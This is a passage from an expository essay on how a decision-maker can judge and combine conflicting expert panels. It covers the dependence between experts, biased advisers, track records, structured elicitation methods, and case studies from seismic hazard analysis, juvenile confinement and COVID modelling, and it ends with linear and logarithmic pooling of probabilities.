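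Levy points out that both sides of a lasting dispute usually have well-qualified people. For example, Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on mainstream science. It is also hard to tell whether a credential fits the question. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespasser" for an expert who judges questions outside their own field. One philosopher applied it to William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Levy objects that climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist does not settle whether Happer is trespassing.

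*What do experts know* warns that expert opinions often include elements, such as values, that lie outside the expert's domain. An epidemiologist who advises closing schools has weighed infections against lost teaching, but has expertise only in the infections. A decision-maker can look for such elements without any expertise by asking what the panel would advise if it cared more about the competing concern, in this case lost teaching.

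A decision-maker could also ask a higher body to appraise the experts, but then she has to decide whether to trust that body. The National Research Council appraised the cocaine studies, and the RAND team disputed its verdict.

### When more experts add nothing

If most other experts side with Panel A, it seems natural to trust Panel A. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this is a mistake. Suppose a decision-maker puts the chance of harm at 5%, and an expert, X, warns that harm is coming. X is right 80% of the time whether or not harm is coming, like the free test in the earlier example, so the warning raises her estimate to about 17%, or odds of 4 to 19. Then another expert, Y, gives the same warning. Her odds should now be multiplied by

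P(Y warns | X warns, harm) / P(Y warns | X warns, no harm)

Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. The numbers here are illustrative.

| How Y arrives at the warning | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Chance of harm after both warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately, as reliably as X | 80% | 20% | 46% |
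| Checks X's reasons and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 24% |
| Repeats X two times in five, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 17% |
| Repeats everything X says | 100% | 100% | 17% |

Goldman calls Y in the bottom two rows a "non-discriminating reflector". Such people add no evidence, however many of them there are. Suppose twenty experts warn of harm, but nineteen of them only repeat the twentieth, while two other experts who judged separately say there is no danger. If those two and the twentieth are all as reliable as X, the evidence favours "no danger" by four to one.

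Experts can also produce this result without copying each other. If X and Y have never met but rely on the same five past cases, whenever those cases mislead X they will also mislead Y. Goldman notes that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. A decision-maker can check whether the panels share members or data and whether one cites the other, but these checks will miss a shared assumption that nobody wrote down.

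Goldman's argument rests on the principle that an opinion wholly dependent on another should carry no extra weight. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) calls this the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

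The principle can fail because followers choose whom to follow, so a follower who only repeats a guru's warning can still add evidence. Suppose one guru is as reliable as X and another guesses, but the decision-maker cannot tell which is which. If one of them warns of harm, her estimate of the chance of harm should rise from 5% to about 9%. She then learns that a follower, who had a 70% chance of picking the reliable guru, has picked this one and repeats the warning. Her estimate should rise again, to about 11%, although the follower has checked nothing. Goldman's formula handles this case correctly, because a follower who tends to choose well is slightly more likely to be repeating a true warning than a false one.

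Barnett (2019) argues in *Belief dependence* that if it was certain in advance that two experts, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as the belief of one of them alone. So there is little point in convening a second panel if the decision-maker already knows that it will endorse the first panel's report.

Levy thinks a novice cannot tell when experts depend on one another too much. Scientists must constantly rely on one another, and a biologist may reasonably ignore a line of research because colleagues have abandoned it. When critics of climate science allege groupthink, only someone who knows the field can say whether its members defer to one another more than they should. This seems right about whole disciplines but is less convincing about two panels of a dozen people each, because a decision-maker can ask whether the members gave their answers before or after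 hearing the others' answers.

The order in which experts speak matters, because those who want a reputation for being right may suppress their own evidence and follow earlier speakers. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) analyse this herding in *Information aggregation in debate*. They find that letting the least expert member speak first, a common remedy, is not always best, and that a committee of more able experts may herd more and reach a worse outcome.

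### Interests, and the value of opposed ones

Goldman considers experts' interests one of the more accessible kinds of evidence. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, because company-sponsored studies so rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, a reader learns a good deal from one that does and very little from the rest.

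In persistent disputes, each side accuses the other of being compromised. Levy acknowledges that climate scientists do not face the direct financial incentives that some of their critics do, but they need grants and want prestige, and he doubts that a novice can weigh one kind of pressure against the other. Even a sincere expert may settle on whichever premise suits the sponsor. A reader can use a funding statement to judge which way the opinion might lean, but not which premise to question. Experts can also disagree without such incentives. The researchers in Breznau and colleagues' study had nothing to gain from any particular result, but still reached different conclusions.

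If every expert has an interest, the decision-maker might still choose which interests to combine. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) work out when a second biased adviser helps. In their main example, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere on a scale. Both advisers know θ exactly, but the decision-maker doesn't, and she loses the square of her error. Each adviser wants her to choose θ + b, where b is his own bias, and everyone knows the biases. The advisers each speak once, in public and one after the other, and they may lie.

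Suppose a decision-maker must choose a number from 0 to 100, and her adviser, who knows the right number, always wants her to choose one 2.5 higher. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would add 2.5 to the truth, so she can't rely on exact figures from him. He can credibly tell her only which of four bands the right number lies in: 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100. An adviser who wants a number 11 too high can credibly distinguish only two bands, below 28 and above 28.

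| Whom she consults | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 833 |
| An adviser who wants 11 too much | 332 |
| An adviser who wants 2.5 too much | 83 |
| Both of them, if both influence her | 247 at best |
| An adviser who wants too little, then the one who wants 11 too much | 9 |

(The figures for consulting nobody and for the opposed pair follow from Krishna and Morgan's formulas; the others are theirs, rescaled.)

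When two advisers are biased in the same direction, a decision-maker does best to ignore the more biased one. The less biased adviser expects his colleague to push for more and adjusts what he says, so she learns less from both than she would from him alone.

A decision-maker can use two advisers with opposed biases to check each other. Suppose the first wants a figure below the truth and the second wants one 11 above it. The first adviser names a figure, and the second accepts it or objects. If he objects, the decision-maker chooses a figure at least 22 higher, which is twice his bias. When the named figure is the truth, he gains nothing by objecting, because 22 above the truth is as far from what he wants as the truth is. When the named figure is too low, he does better by objecting, and the first adviser ends up with a figure above the truth. The first adviser therefore does best by naming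 the true figure. This fails only near the top of the scale, above 78, where adding 22 would exceed any figure the decision-maker could sensibly choose.

Krishna and Morgan prove that adding an adviser with the opposite bias always helps if the original adviser is not an extremist, meaning someone whose bias is at least half the length of the scale. Two opposed extremists reveal nothing, and an extremist paired with a moderate may be useful only if the moderate speaks last. The published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

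These results depend heavily on the advisers knowing the answer and the decision-maker knowing their biases. Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that real experts have imperfect and different information, which gives the decision-maker a reason to consult a second expert even if both are biased in the same direction. The model also excludes honest disagreement, because both advisers know the same θ and differ only in what they want. A panel that leans one way because of an assumption it has never noticed is not withholding anything, so the threat of an objection will not make it more candid. An opponent may still expose the assumption, but the model does not include that benefit.

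### Track records

Goldman thinks that past success may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. A prediction that only an expert could make in advance is often one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when many wrong answers were possible, probably isn't guessing. Goldman concedes that novices can seldom obtain the records. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

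Panels' track records accumulate slowly when the harms they predict are rare. Suppose Panel A gives a 2% chance of harm in each of ten similar cases, Panel B gives 20%, and no harm occurs in any of them. That outcome is about 7.6 times as likely if Panel A is right as if Panel B is, which is fairly strong evidence for Panel A. If Panel B had said 5%, the outcome would be only 1.4 times as likely.

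Levy adds that the parties to a dispute often disagree about what counts as success. If brakes work after a repair, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Mortality is one of the easier outcomes to measure, yet experts still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered it. An expert's good record may also have depended on an assumption that held in past cases but fails in the present one, and both the expert and the reader may miss the change.

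In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community of scientists whose track records are complete, correctly scored and visible to everyone. Each scientist tosses the same biased coin once per round, for 100 rounds, and tries to work out its bias. Some interpret their tosses more accurately than others. A scientist's track record is the average accuracy of their predictions for the next toss.

When the scientists form their beliefs from their own tosses alone, those with the best records attract the most recognition, and recognition becomes a good guide to accuracy. Huang then lets the scientists also move towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. Averaged over 600 runs, the community becomes less accurate, and recognition becomes a much poorer guide to who is accurate.

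This starts with luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, others copy them, and the errors spread. The errors persist because opinions have by then converged, and track records cannot distinguish people whose predictions are nearly the same. Huang gives the example of two scientists who estimate a true bias of 0.7 as 0.70 and 0.72. By a rough calculation, it would take more than 8,000 tosses for the difference in their average scores to reach two standard errors.

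Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until round 51 before listening to anyone, and a little when half of them chose whom to listen to at random. Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult and the most reliable do come to lead, so the pessimistic result isn't inevitable. That result comes from a simulation, which doesn't show how often real fields go wrong this way, but it does weaken the case for a popular shortcut, trusting whoever the experts themselves most respect. Decision-makers have more reason to rely on a long record that the expert built up before starting to follow everyone else. Formulas that weight experts by past performance need the same kind of record.

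### Should novices stop trying?

Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria help people extend trust they already have but cannot create it where there is none. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the people they appoint. Someone who trusts a network of climate sceptics also looks at credentials, track records and funding, but relies on that network to say which ones count. Telling either of them to check more carefully would change little. Levy would rather change the environment so that the signs people already use to judge trustworthiness become more reliable. He compares this to the rules and trade associations that developed when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally.

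His case is strong for public controversies, in which well-funded people deliberately imitate expertise. He argues that if a track record could settle such a dispute, it would already have done so. The argument is weaker for a new disagreement between two panels that a ministry commissioned itself, because nobody has yet tried the easy checks. The ministry can also create evidence that a newspaper reader cannot, such as by asking both panels identical questions and keeping the members apart until they have answered. It still has to trust somebody's judgment about whom to invite.

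### How people respond to conflicting experts

Experiments suggest that people can misjudge how much experts agree even when they know how many take each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and gave some of them comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts overall, and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy on the high-consensus issues. Because they already knew the full count, the comments should not have changed how much agreement they perceived. A decision-maker who hears one witness from each side is in the same position, but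 usually doesn't know the count.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for repeated information. Participants estimated an unknown number from several sources whose reports overlapped. In a simplified version, four independent readings are 200, 100, 100 and 100, which average 125. The participant sees the reading of 200 and three reports that each average it with one of the other readings, so she sees 200, 150, 150 and 150. Averaging these gives 162.5, which is too high because the reading of 200 is included in all four. Many participants made this kind of error, although most had the arithmetical skill to avoid it. Drawing their attention to the overlap greatly reduced the error, so telling a decision-maker which panels share a source may be enough to prevent it.

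Conflict between experts also affects how professionals price risk, though apparently not always in the same direction. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked insurers in the United States to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers saw either a well-specified probability, a range on which the experts agreed, or precise estimates that conflicted. They charged more when given a range or conflicting estimates than when given a well-specified probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for fires they tended to charge less.

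### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least expertise.

1. Did both panels answer the same question, over the same period and with the same definition of harm? If not, the conflict may disappear.
2. Had either panel seen the other's answer, and do they share members, data or a model? Panels that would have agreed whatever the truth count as one.
3. Who gains from each answer? If both panels lean the same way, find a critic who leans the other way, preferably not an extremist, and allow a reply.
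4. Has either panel made dated forecasts on similar questions that have since been settled? A handful of successes is weak evidence, particularly for rare events.
5. Do the members have credentials in the field that the question belongs to? This is better for excluding people than for choosing between them.
6. Which objections has each panel answered in writing, and which has it conceded? This comes last because a skilled arguer can do well on it without being right.

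If the panels still look equally credible, the decision-maker has no good reason to pick one, and her choice would probably just follow her own preferences.

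## Finding the assumptions behind a disagreement

A decision-maker who has no good reason to pick either panel can still find out why they disagree, without judging which is right. She needs a facilitator with no stake in the answer to run the exchange, and enough of the panels' time for two rounds of questions.

The facilitator first settles on one precisely worded question, such as "What is the chance that the harm occurs at this site by the end of next year, if nobody takes the precaution?" Without the last clause, a panel could give a lower figure only because it expects someone to take the precaution.

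Each panel then writes down its answer and its reasons before it sees the other's. Panel A says 2% and Panel B says 20%, as before. The facilitator sorts the differences by what would resolve them. If the panels read a word differently, he rewrites the question. If Panel B has seen a report that Panel A hasn't, he gives it to Panel A. If the panels value the harm differently, he refers that difference to the decision-maker. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from differences between the panels' models.

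In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) give detailed advice on sorting disagreements by type in studies of earthquake risk. Experts may disagree about scientific hypotheses, how to read a data set, what numbers to put into a model, or only how uncertain to be. When Budnitz and colleagues separated these types in their own workshops, they found some disagreements that nobody had intended and many points of agreement, and one participant said at the end that it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

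Next, each panel summarizes the other's case until the other agrees the summary is accurate. Budnitz and colleagues call this active listening. They say a listener has understood someone's reasoning only when they can explain it back to that person, even if they disagree with it. This step helps reveal unstated assumptions. For example, Panel A cannot explain how Panel B gets from a handful of past cases to 20% without stating the premise that Panel B left out.

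Suppose the premise, X, is that the present case has the same hidden fault as the past case that ended in harm. The facilitator then asks each panel to estimate separately how likely X is, how likely the harm is if X is true, and how likely the harm is if X is false.

| | Chance that X holds | Chance of harm if X holds | Chance of harm if not | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 4% | 25% | 1% | 2% |
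| Panel B | 79% | 25% | 1% | 20% |

The overall figure is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of X:

P(harm) = 0.25 · P(X) + 0.01 · (1 − P(X))

The panels' estimates of the harm differ only because the panels disagree about whether X holds. A question is called a crux when experts disagree about it and its answer would change their conclusions. If both panels learned that X holds, both would say 25%, and if they learned that it doesn't, both would say 1%. The precaution is worth buying above 8%, so learning whether X holds would settle whether to buy it.

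Real panels will seldom agree so closely on the conditional figures. When they don't, the facilitator can swap one panel's figures into the other's estimate, one at a time. Suppose Panel B had put the chance of harm at 40% if X holds, and the chance of X at 49%, which still gives 20% overall. If Panel A adopted only Panel B's 40%, its estimate would rise from 2% to 2.6%, still below the threshold. If it adopted only Panel B's chance of X, its estimate would rise to about 13%, above the threshold. The panels should therefore spend their time discussing how likely X is.

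Finally, both panels answer the original question again in private and explain any changes. If their answers still differ, the decision-maker can pool them.

### What it is worth to know X

If the decision-maker trusts the panels equally, she puts the chance of X at about 42% and the chance of harm at 11%. She buys the precaution, at a cost of 8. If she could learn whether X holds before deciding, she would buy the precaution only if it did. Otherwise she would go without and expect to lose 1. Her expected cost would be

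0.417 × 8 + 0.583 × 1 ≈ 3.9

Knowing about X is therefore worth about 4.1 units to her, roughly half the price of the precaution.

Finding the assumptions behind the disagreement is worth more than knowing which panel to believe. If an infallible judge of experts told the decision-maker which panel's estimate to adopt, she would go without the precaution on Panel A's estimate (an expected loss of 2) and buy it on Panel B's (a cost of 8). The average is 5, a saving of only 3.

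Both panels would value the inquiry less than the decision-maker does. Finding out whether X is true is worth 0.7 units by Panel A's figures, because Panel A is already nearly sure that X is false, and 1.5 units by Panel B's. A decision-maker therefore may not be able to rely on the experts to propose the most useful research.

The most she should pay to find out whether X holds is 4.1 units. An inspection that is right 80% of the time, both when X holds and when it doesn't, is worth about 1.9 units. If nobody can investigate X before she has to act, the breakdown doesn't help her with this decision, though she knows what to watch for afterwards.

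### Delphi, IDEA and adversarial collaboration

Several established methods carry out parts of this procedure. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is a series of anonymous questionnaires. After each round, a moderator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons for the extreme ones, and everyone answers again. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague or change one's mind. But the experts don't have to state an opponent's case, and if the moderator circulates only the median, they don't see each other's reasons. Each questionnaire takes little of an expert's time, but a full exercise can last months, and participants tend to drop out.

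In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple combinations of separate individuals' answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured methods. Many of the experiments tested students on general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists who hold rival models.

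The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, participants give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then see one another's answers without names, discuss what the question means and what evidence bears on it, and privately answer again. The facilitator pools the second answers, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus. The protocol takes more time than a single survey and needs a facilitator who can keep the discussion focused on reasons.

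In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a test of the protocol in which 76 people, in eight groups, forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones. Discussion also cleared up ambiguous wording and further improved the judgments. Some of the protocol's success came from averaging, which doesn't require discussion.

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design a test together, often with a neutral arbiter, and say beforehand what each result would mean. This method goes furthest towards exposing assumptions, because the parties must agree on what they disagree about before testing it. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments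 and traced most of the conflict to how the experimenters assigned goals. Erez's instructions had been curt, while Latham's had explained why the goal was reasonable, a difference neither had thought of as part of the theory.

Such projects can take years, and they need opponents who are willing to work together. They don't always settle the matter either. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tested a dispute about how people judge probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still disagreed when they published in 2001. The evidence for the method consists largely of individual cases like these, and disputes in which one side refused to take part never enter the record. (Forecasters who disagree about the risks of AI have tried it too.)

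There is better evidence that Delphi and IDEA improve accuracy than there is for adversarial collaboration, which has better examples of exposing the assumptions behind a disagreement. For a decision-maker with a few weeks, the sensible choice is probably an IDEA-style exercise in which the facilitator also asks each side to state the other's case.

### The two earthquake studies

A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. In the 1980s, two groups drew these curves for nuclear power plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are so rare that experts can interpret the record very differently. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The commission also recommended that the industry make its own estimates, and a group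 of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do so for 56 sites.

The Livermore team questioned 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur, and five on how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into six teams and had its own analysts combine several models of the shaking. Both groups published in 1989. At most sites their mean hazard curves differed significantly, but their median curves were much closer. Budnitz and colleagues recall that the difference caused "considerable consternation" because it mattered for policy.

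If two panels' means differ but their medians don't, this suggests that a few extreme values are responsible. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 93 in 100,000. The median is 2 and the mean is 20, and one expert's estimate accounts for almost all of the mean. Something like this seems to have happened at Livermore. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* records that a single input, labelled AE5, dominated some of the study's results, and that the mean curve might not be realistic.

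The way the Livermore team had put its questions also inflated the mean. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, explains the problem. Seismologists commonly assume that the number N of earthquakes of magnitude m follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log N = a − b·m

In the 1980s, the questionnaires asked the experts for a and b, and then for the uncertainty in each. This led to unrealistically high estimates of how often large earthquakes occur.

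For example, with a = 4 and b = 1, the formula gives one earthquake of magnitude 4 a year and one of magnitude 7 every thousand years. An expert might accept that a could be as high as 4.5, and that b could be as low as 0.9, without endorsing the combination. Together, those values make the magnitude 7 earthquake sixteen times as frequent. They also imply eight earthquakes of magnitude 4 a year, which anyone who had looked at the local record would reject. As Budnitz and colleagues point out, the two numbers are usually correlated, and experts who don't see the results of their own answers can easily miss this.

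In 1992 and 1993, the Livermore team interviewed its experts again, one by one. It showed them curves based on the historical record and on their earlier answers, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but every expert's uncertainty shrank considerably. The team also held a workshop on the latest research into ground shaking and questioned the shaking experts again. The estimated mean hazard for fairly strong shaking, at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, fell by a factor of 5 to 30, which brought it closer to EPRI's. The new answers about earthquake rates lowered it by a factor of about 5, and the new answers about shaking lowered it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

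By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI had set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations. Some sponsors and participants had wanted the committee to resolve the conflict between the studies, but it chose to draw lessons from the whole field instead. Its most important conclusion was that such differences arise from procedure rather than technical matters. According to the National Research Council, which reviewed its work, the committee believed that serious discrepancies had come from how each study derived its inputs, even though competent specialists had done the work.

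The conclusion is plausible but broader than the evidence supports. Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap, and that they did not check either study for errors. The Livermore revision is more direct evidence, at least for earthquake rates, where the experts' preferred values stayed much the same while the result fell fivefold. For shaking, the experts had new research as well as new questions, so no one can say how much of that change came from the new procedure. The revision also doesn't show that the lower figures are more accurate.

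The committee recommended that one person or a small team take responsibility for the combined result, and that experts evaluate every model rather than advocate their own. Experts should also see what their answers imply before they commit to them. On complex questions, each expert first gives a personal estimate and then estimates what the whole informed scientific community would say. The form of the question matters too. In the committee's ground-motion workshops, experts disagreed when they had to name the one model they would use, but gave remarkably similar weights when they spread them over all the models.

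The committee believed that most questions do not justify a full panel and that a single analyst who consults the literature and the experts can handle them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its later guidance that the committee's four levels of study increase in complexity and cost.

### One set of court records, opposite conclusions

The facilitator in these examples needs experts who are willing to attend several meetings. An analyst with a data set can work alone, starting with no assumptions and adding them one at a time to find the crucial one. Manski calls this a layered analysis. He and the criminologist Daniel Nagin published one in 1998 on a long dispute about confining young offenders. Some researchers hold that offending has treatable causes and that confinement in a residential facility makes treatment possible. Others hold that confinement makes reoffending more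 likely, because it marks a young person as deviant and surrounds them with other offenders.

*Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok 2008) gives the figures from Manski and Nagin's study of juvenile court records in Utah. Of 13,197 juveniles, judges sent 11% to residential treatment. Within two years, 77% of that group had reoffended, compared with 59% of the others. If judges had sentenced at random, the 18-point gap would measure the effect of residential treatment. But they may well have sent the juveniles who were most likely to reoffend anyway.

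The records cannot show how the juveniles would have behaved under the sentence they didn't receive. If the judges had confined everyone, all or none of the juveniles they spared might have reoffended, so the overall rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 97%. If they had confined no one, it could have been anywhere from 53% to 64%. Compulsory confinement might therefore lower reoffending by up to 56 points or raise it by up to 44. Without assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so more records of the same kind would never show whether confinement reduces reoffending.

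Manski and Nagin then tried two alternative assumptions about judges, that they choose whichever sentence makes the offender less likely to reoffend or that they confine the higher-risk offenders. To each they added that juveniles in different court districts respond alike to the same sentence, even though the districts sentence differently. Under this added assumption, each district gives its own range for the same effect, and the true effect must lie where the ranges overlap. The results below are for the 3,072 juveniles with at least two earlier referrals to the juvenile justice system.

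| Assumption | Effect of compulsory confinement on reoffending, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −65 to +35 |
| Judges minimise reoffending | −4 to +13 |
| Judges confine the higher-risk offenders | −65 to +2 |
| Judges minimise reoffending, and districts respond alike | +2 to +6 |
| Judges confine the higher-risk offenders, and districts respond alike | −62 to −11 |

If judges already choose the sentence that works best for each juvenile, confining those they did not confine would either increase reoffending or make no difference. Confinement could then help only the few they already confine, most of whom reoffend anyway. If judges instead confine the higher-risk offenders, those offenders would have reoffended more than the others under either sentence. Confinement could then be adding at most the observed gap in reoffending, which is only 2 points in this group.

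The same records thus imply that confinement makes matters either worse or much better, depending on what one believes about judges. The reversal is less clear for juveniles with no earlier referrals, whose ranges in the last two rows would be +6 to +46 and −43 to +3, because the second range includes zero.

The two schools of criminologists disagreed about what confinement does to young people. To learn anything from these records, they would first have to agree on how judges in Utah choose sentences. That question is easier for an outsider to investigate, because she could interview judges or look at how they explain their decisions. She might also find that neither assumption holds, since judges may weigh risk, treatment and punishment together. In that case, only the wide range in the top row would be safe to use.

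### Sixteen teams and one county

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-round exercise run during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixteen teams with 17 models projected outcomes for the same imaginary US county of 100,000 people. The county could keep its nonessential workplaces closed for six months, reopen them immediately, or reopen them at one of two points in between. For each policy, the teams gave probabilities for infections, deaths, peak hospital use, a new outbreak and days of closure.

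In the first round, the teams gave widely varying figures for how many days workplaces would be closed. This should have been trivial to calculate, since a closure from 15 May to 15 November lasts 184 days. But some teams had counted from the first stay-at-home order or from the declaration of an emergency, and one had adjusted for how many businesses were essential. A reader who saw only the numbers could have mistaken these different assumptions for a scientific disagreement.

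The organisers then showed the teams all the results, labelled with letters to hide which team had produced each one, and an independent facilitator led a discussion. The facilitator tried to remove differences of interpretation but leave scientific ones alone, so the organisers did not expect the results to converge in any particular direction. In the second round, every team gave the same figure for days closed under that policy. The discussion also showed that one policy was badly chosen. It reopened workplaces when new cases fell to 1% of their peak, but in several models cases never fell that far, so the policy was the same as staying closed. The organisers changed the threshold to 5%.

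The models still differed widely in the projected size of the epidemic, but they ranked the policies in much the same order for health, and all of them projected the most infections under immediate reopening. The pooled median was 48,100 infections with immediate reopening and 8,527 with continued closure. Resolving the disagreement about size would therefore not change the decision of an official who only wanted fewer infections, but it could change how many beds a hospital manager prepared. The trade-off between infections and closed businesses depended on values, so the projections could inform that choice but not settle it.

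Shea and colleagues had less success explaining the differences that remained. Each team had filled in a long checklist on its model's structure and assumptions, but nothing in the checklists obviously predicted the results. Breznau and colleagues had the same trouble with their coded research decisions. A list of assumptions does not show which ones affect the results, so a more direct test would be to rerun each model with a rival's assumption in place of its own, much like swapping figures between Panels A and B. This would take the teams longer.

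The exercise already took a lot of staff time. The median team spent 64 hours and one spent 1,000, mostly without funding. The first results took about a month and the final results another month. Shea and colleagues argue that the second round saves time overall, because people who use models ask for clarifications anyway. In an emergency, officials could act on the first-round results and revise later.

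Shea and colleagues checked the pooled projection for continued closure against 84 real counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The projection had a median of 73 deaths, with the middle half of its distribution between 12 and 228, while the counties' median was 48. The projection was reasonable but very wide. The comparison covers only the final projections, so it does not show that the discussion made them more accurate.

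### Signs that the procedure has failed

Convergence can be a bad sign. If Panels A and B both move to 11% in the second round and neither can say what changed its mind, they have probably split the difference. The decision-maker would then buy the precaution for 8 and never hear about X, which was worth 4.1 units to her. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 people answered factual questions several times. Those who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Budnitz and colleagues warn that a consensus may reflect negotiation and strong personalities, and may not match what any reasonable individual in the room believes. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to converge, as does telling the experts at the start that the exercise can succeed without agreement.

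Panels may also agree on the wording of a statement but not on its meaning. Both might sign a statement that the harm is "unlikely but possible" when one means 2% and the other means 20%. The facilitator can test for this by asking each panel separately to turn the statement into a number or to say what it would imply in a particular case. The teams in the outbreak study had all accepted the phrase "days closed" until they had to calculate it.

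Assumptions that nobody present disputes are the hardest to notice. In the running example, the panels agree that the chance of harm is 1% if X does not hold, so the facilitator has no reason to question that figure. If the true figure were 10%, the decision-maker should buy the precaution whether or not X holds, and learning about X should not change her decision. But if an expensive inquiry into the crux found that X does not hold, she would rely on the 1% figure and go without a precaution she needed.

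The SSHAC procedure does little to guard against a mistake that the whole field shares, because it aims to represent what the informed scientific community believes, and a faithful summary of those beliefs will include the mistake. It deals well with a lone expert whose extreme view the evidence does not support, since that expert may admit that hardly anyone in the field agrees. To look for such shared mistakes, a facilitator can invite someone from a neighbouring discipline, or ask both panels to imagine that they have turned out to be badly wrong and to explain why. A layered analysis is more systematic, because it begins with no assumptions and the analyst has to write down each one she adds, including those that everybody accepts.

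## Combining experts' probabilities

Suppose the two panels still give probabilities of 2% and 20% after sharing their evidence and explaining each other's case. If the decision-maker has to act before anyone can settle the main point they disagree on, she may want to pool the two probabilities. Here, whether she buys the precaution depends on which formula she uses.

### Two averages, two decisions

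The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, it gives 11%.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. For a yes/no event, this comes to a geometric mean of the experts' odds:

odds = o₁^w₁ · o₂^w₂ · … · oₙ^wₙ

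Panel A's odds are 1 to 49 and Panel B's are 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1/196, and the square root of that is 1/14. Odds of 1 to 14 are a probability of 6.7%.

The precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 8%, so she buys it if she uses the linear pool but not if she uses the logarithmic one. The choice of pool can still change her decision when the panels have unequal weights. With the linear pool, she buys if Panel B gets more than a third of the weight, and with the logarithmic pool, only if it gets more than 58%.

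The results differ because the linear pool depends on differences between probabilities and the logarithmic pool on ratios between odds. If Panel A lowered its estimate from 2% to 0.2%, the linear pool would fall only from 11% to 10.1%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 6.7% to 2.2%. If Panel A said zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever Panel B thought, so one overconfident expert can determine the result.

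The linear pool has the opposite weakness. In the earlier example of five earthquake experts, who put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 93 in 100,000, the linear pool gives 20 in 100,000 and the logarithmic pool about 3.5. The lower figure is better if the fifth expert has made a mistake, and the higher one may be better if he has noticed something the others missed.

### What each formula keeps and loses

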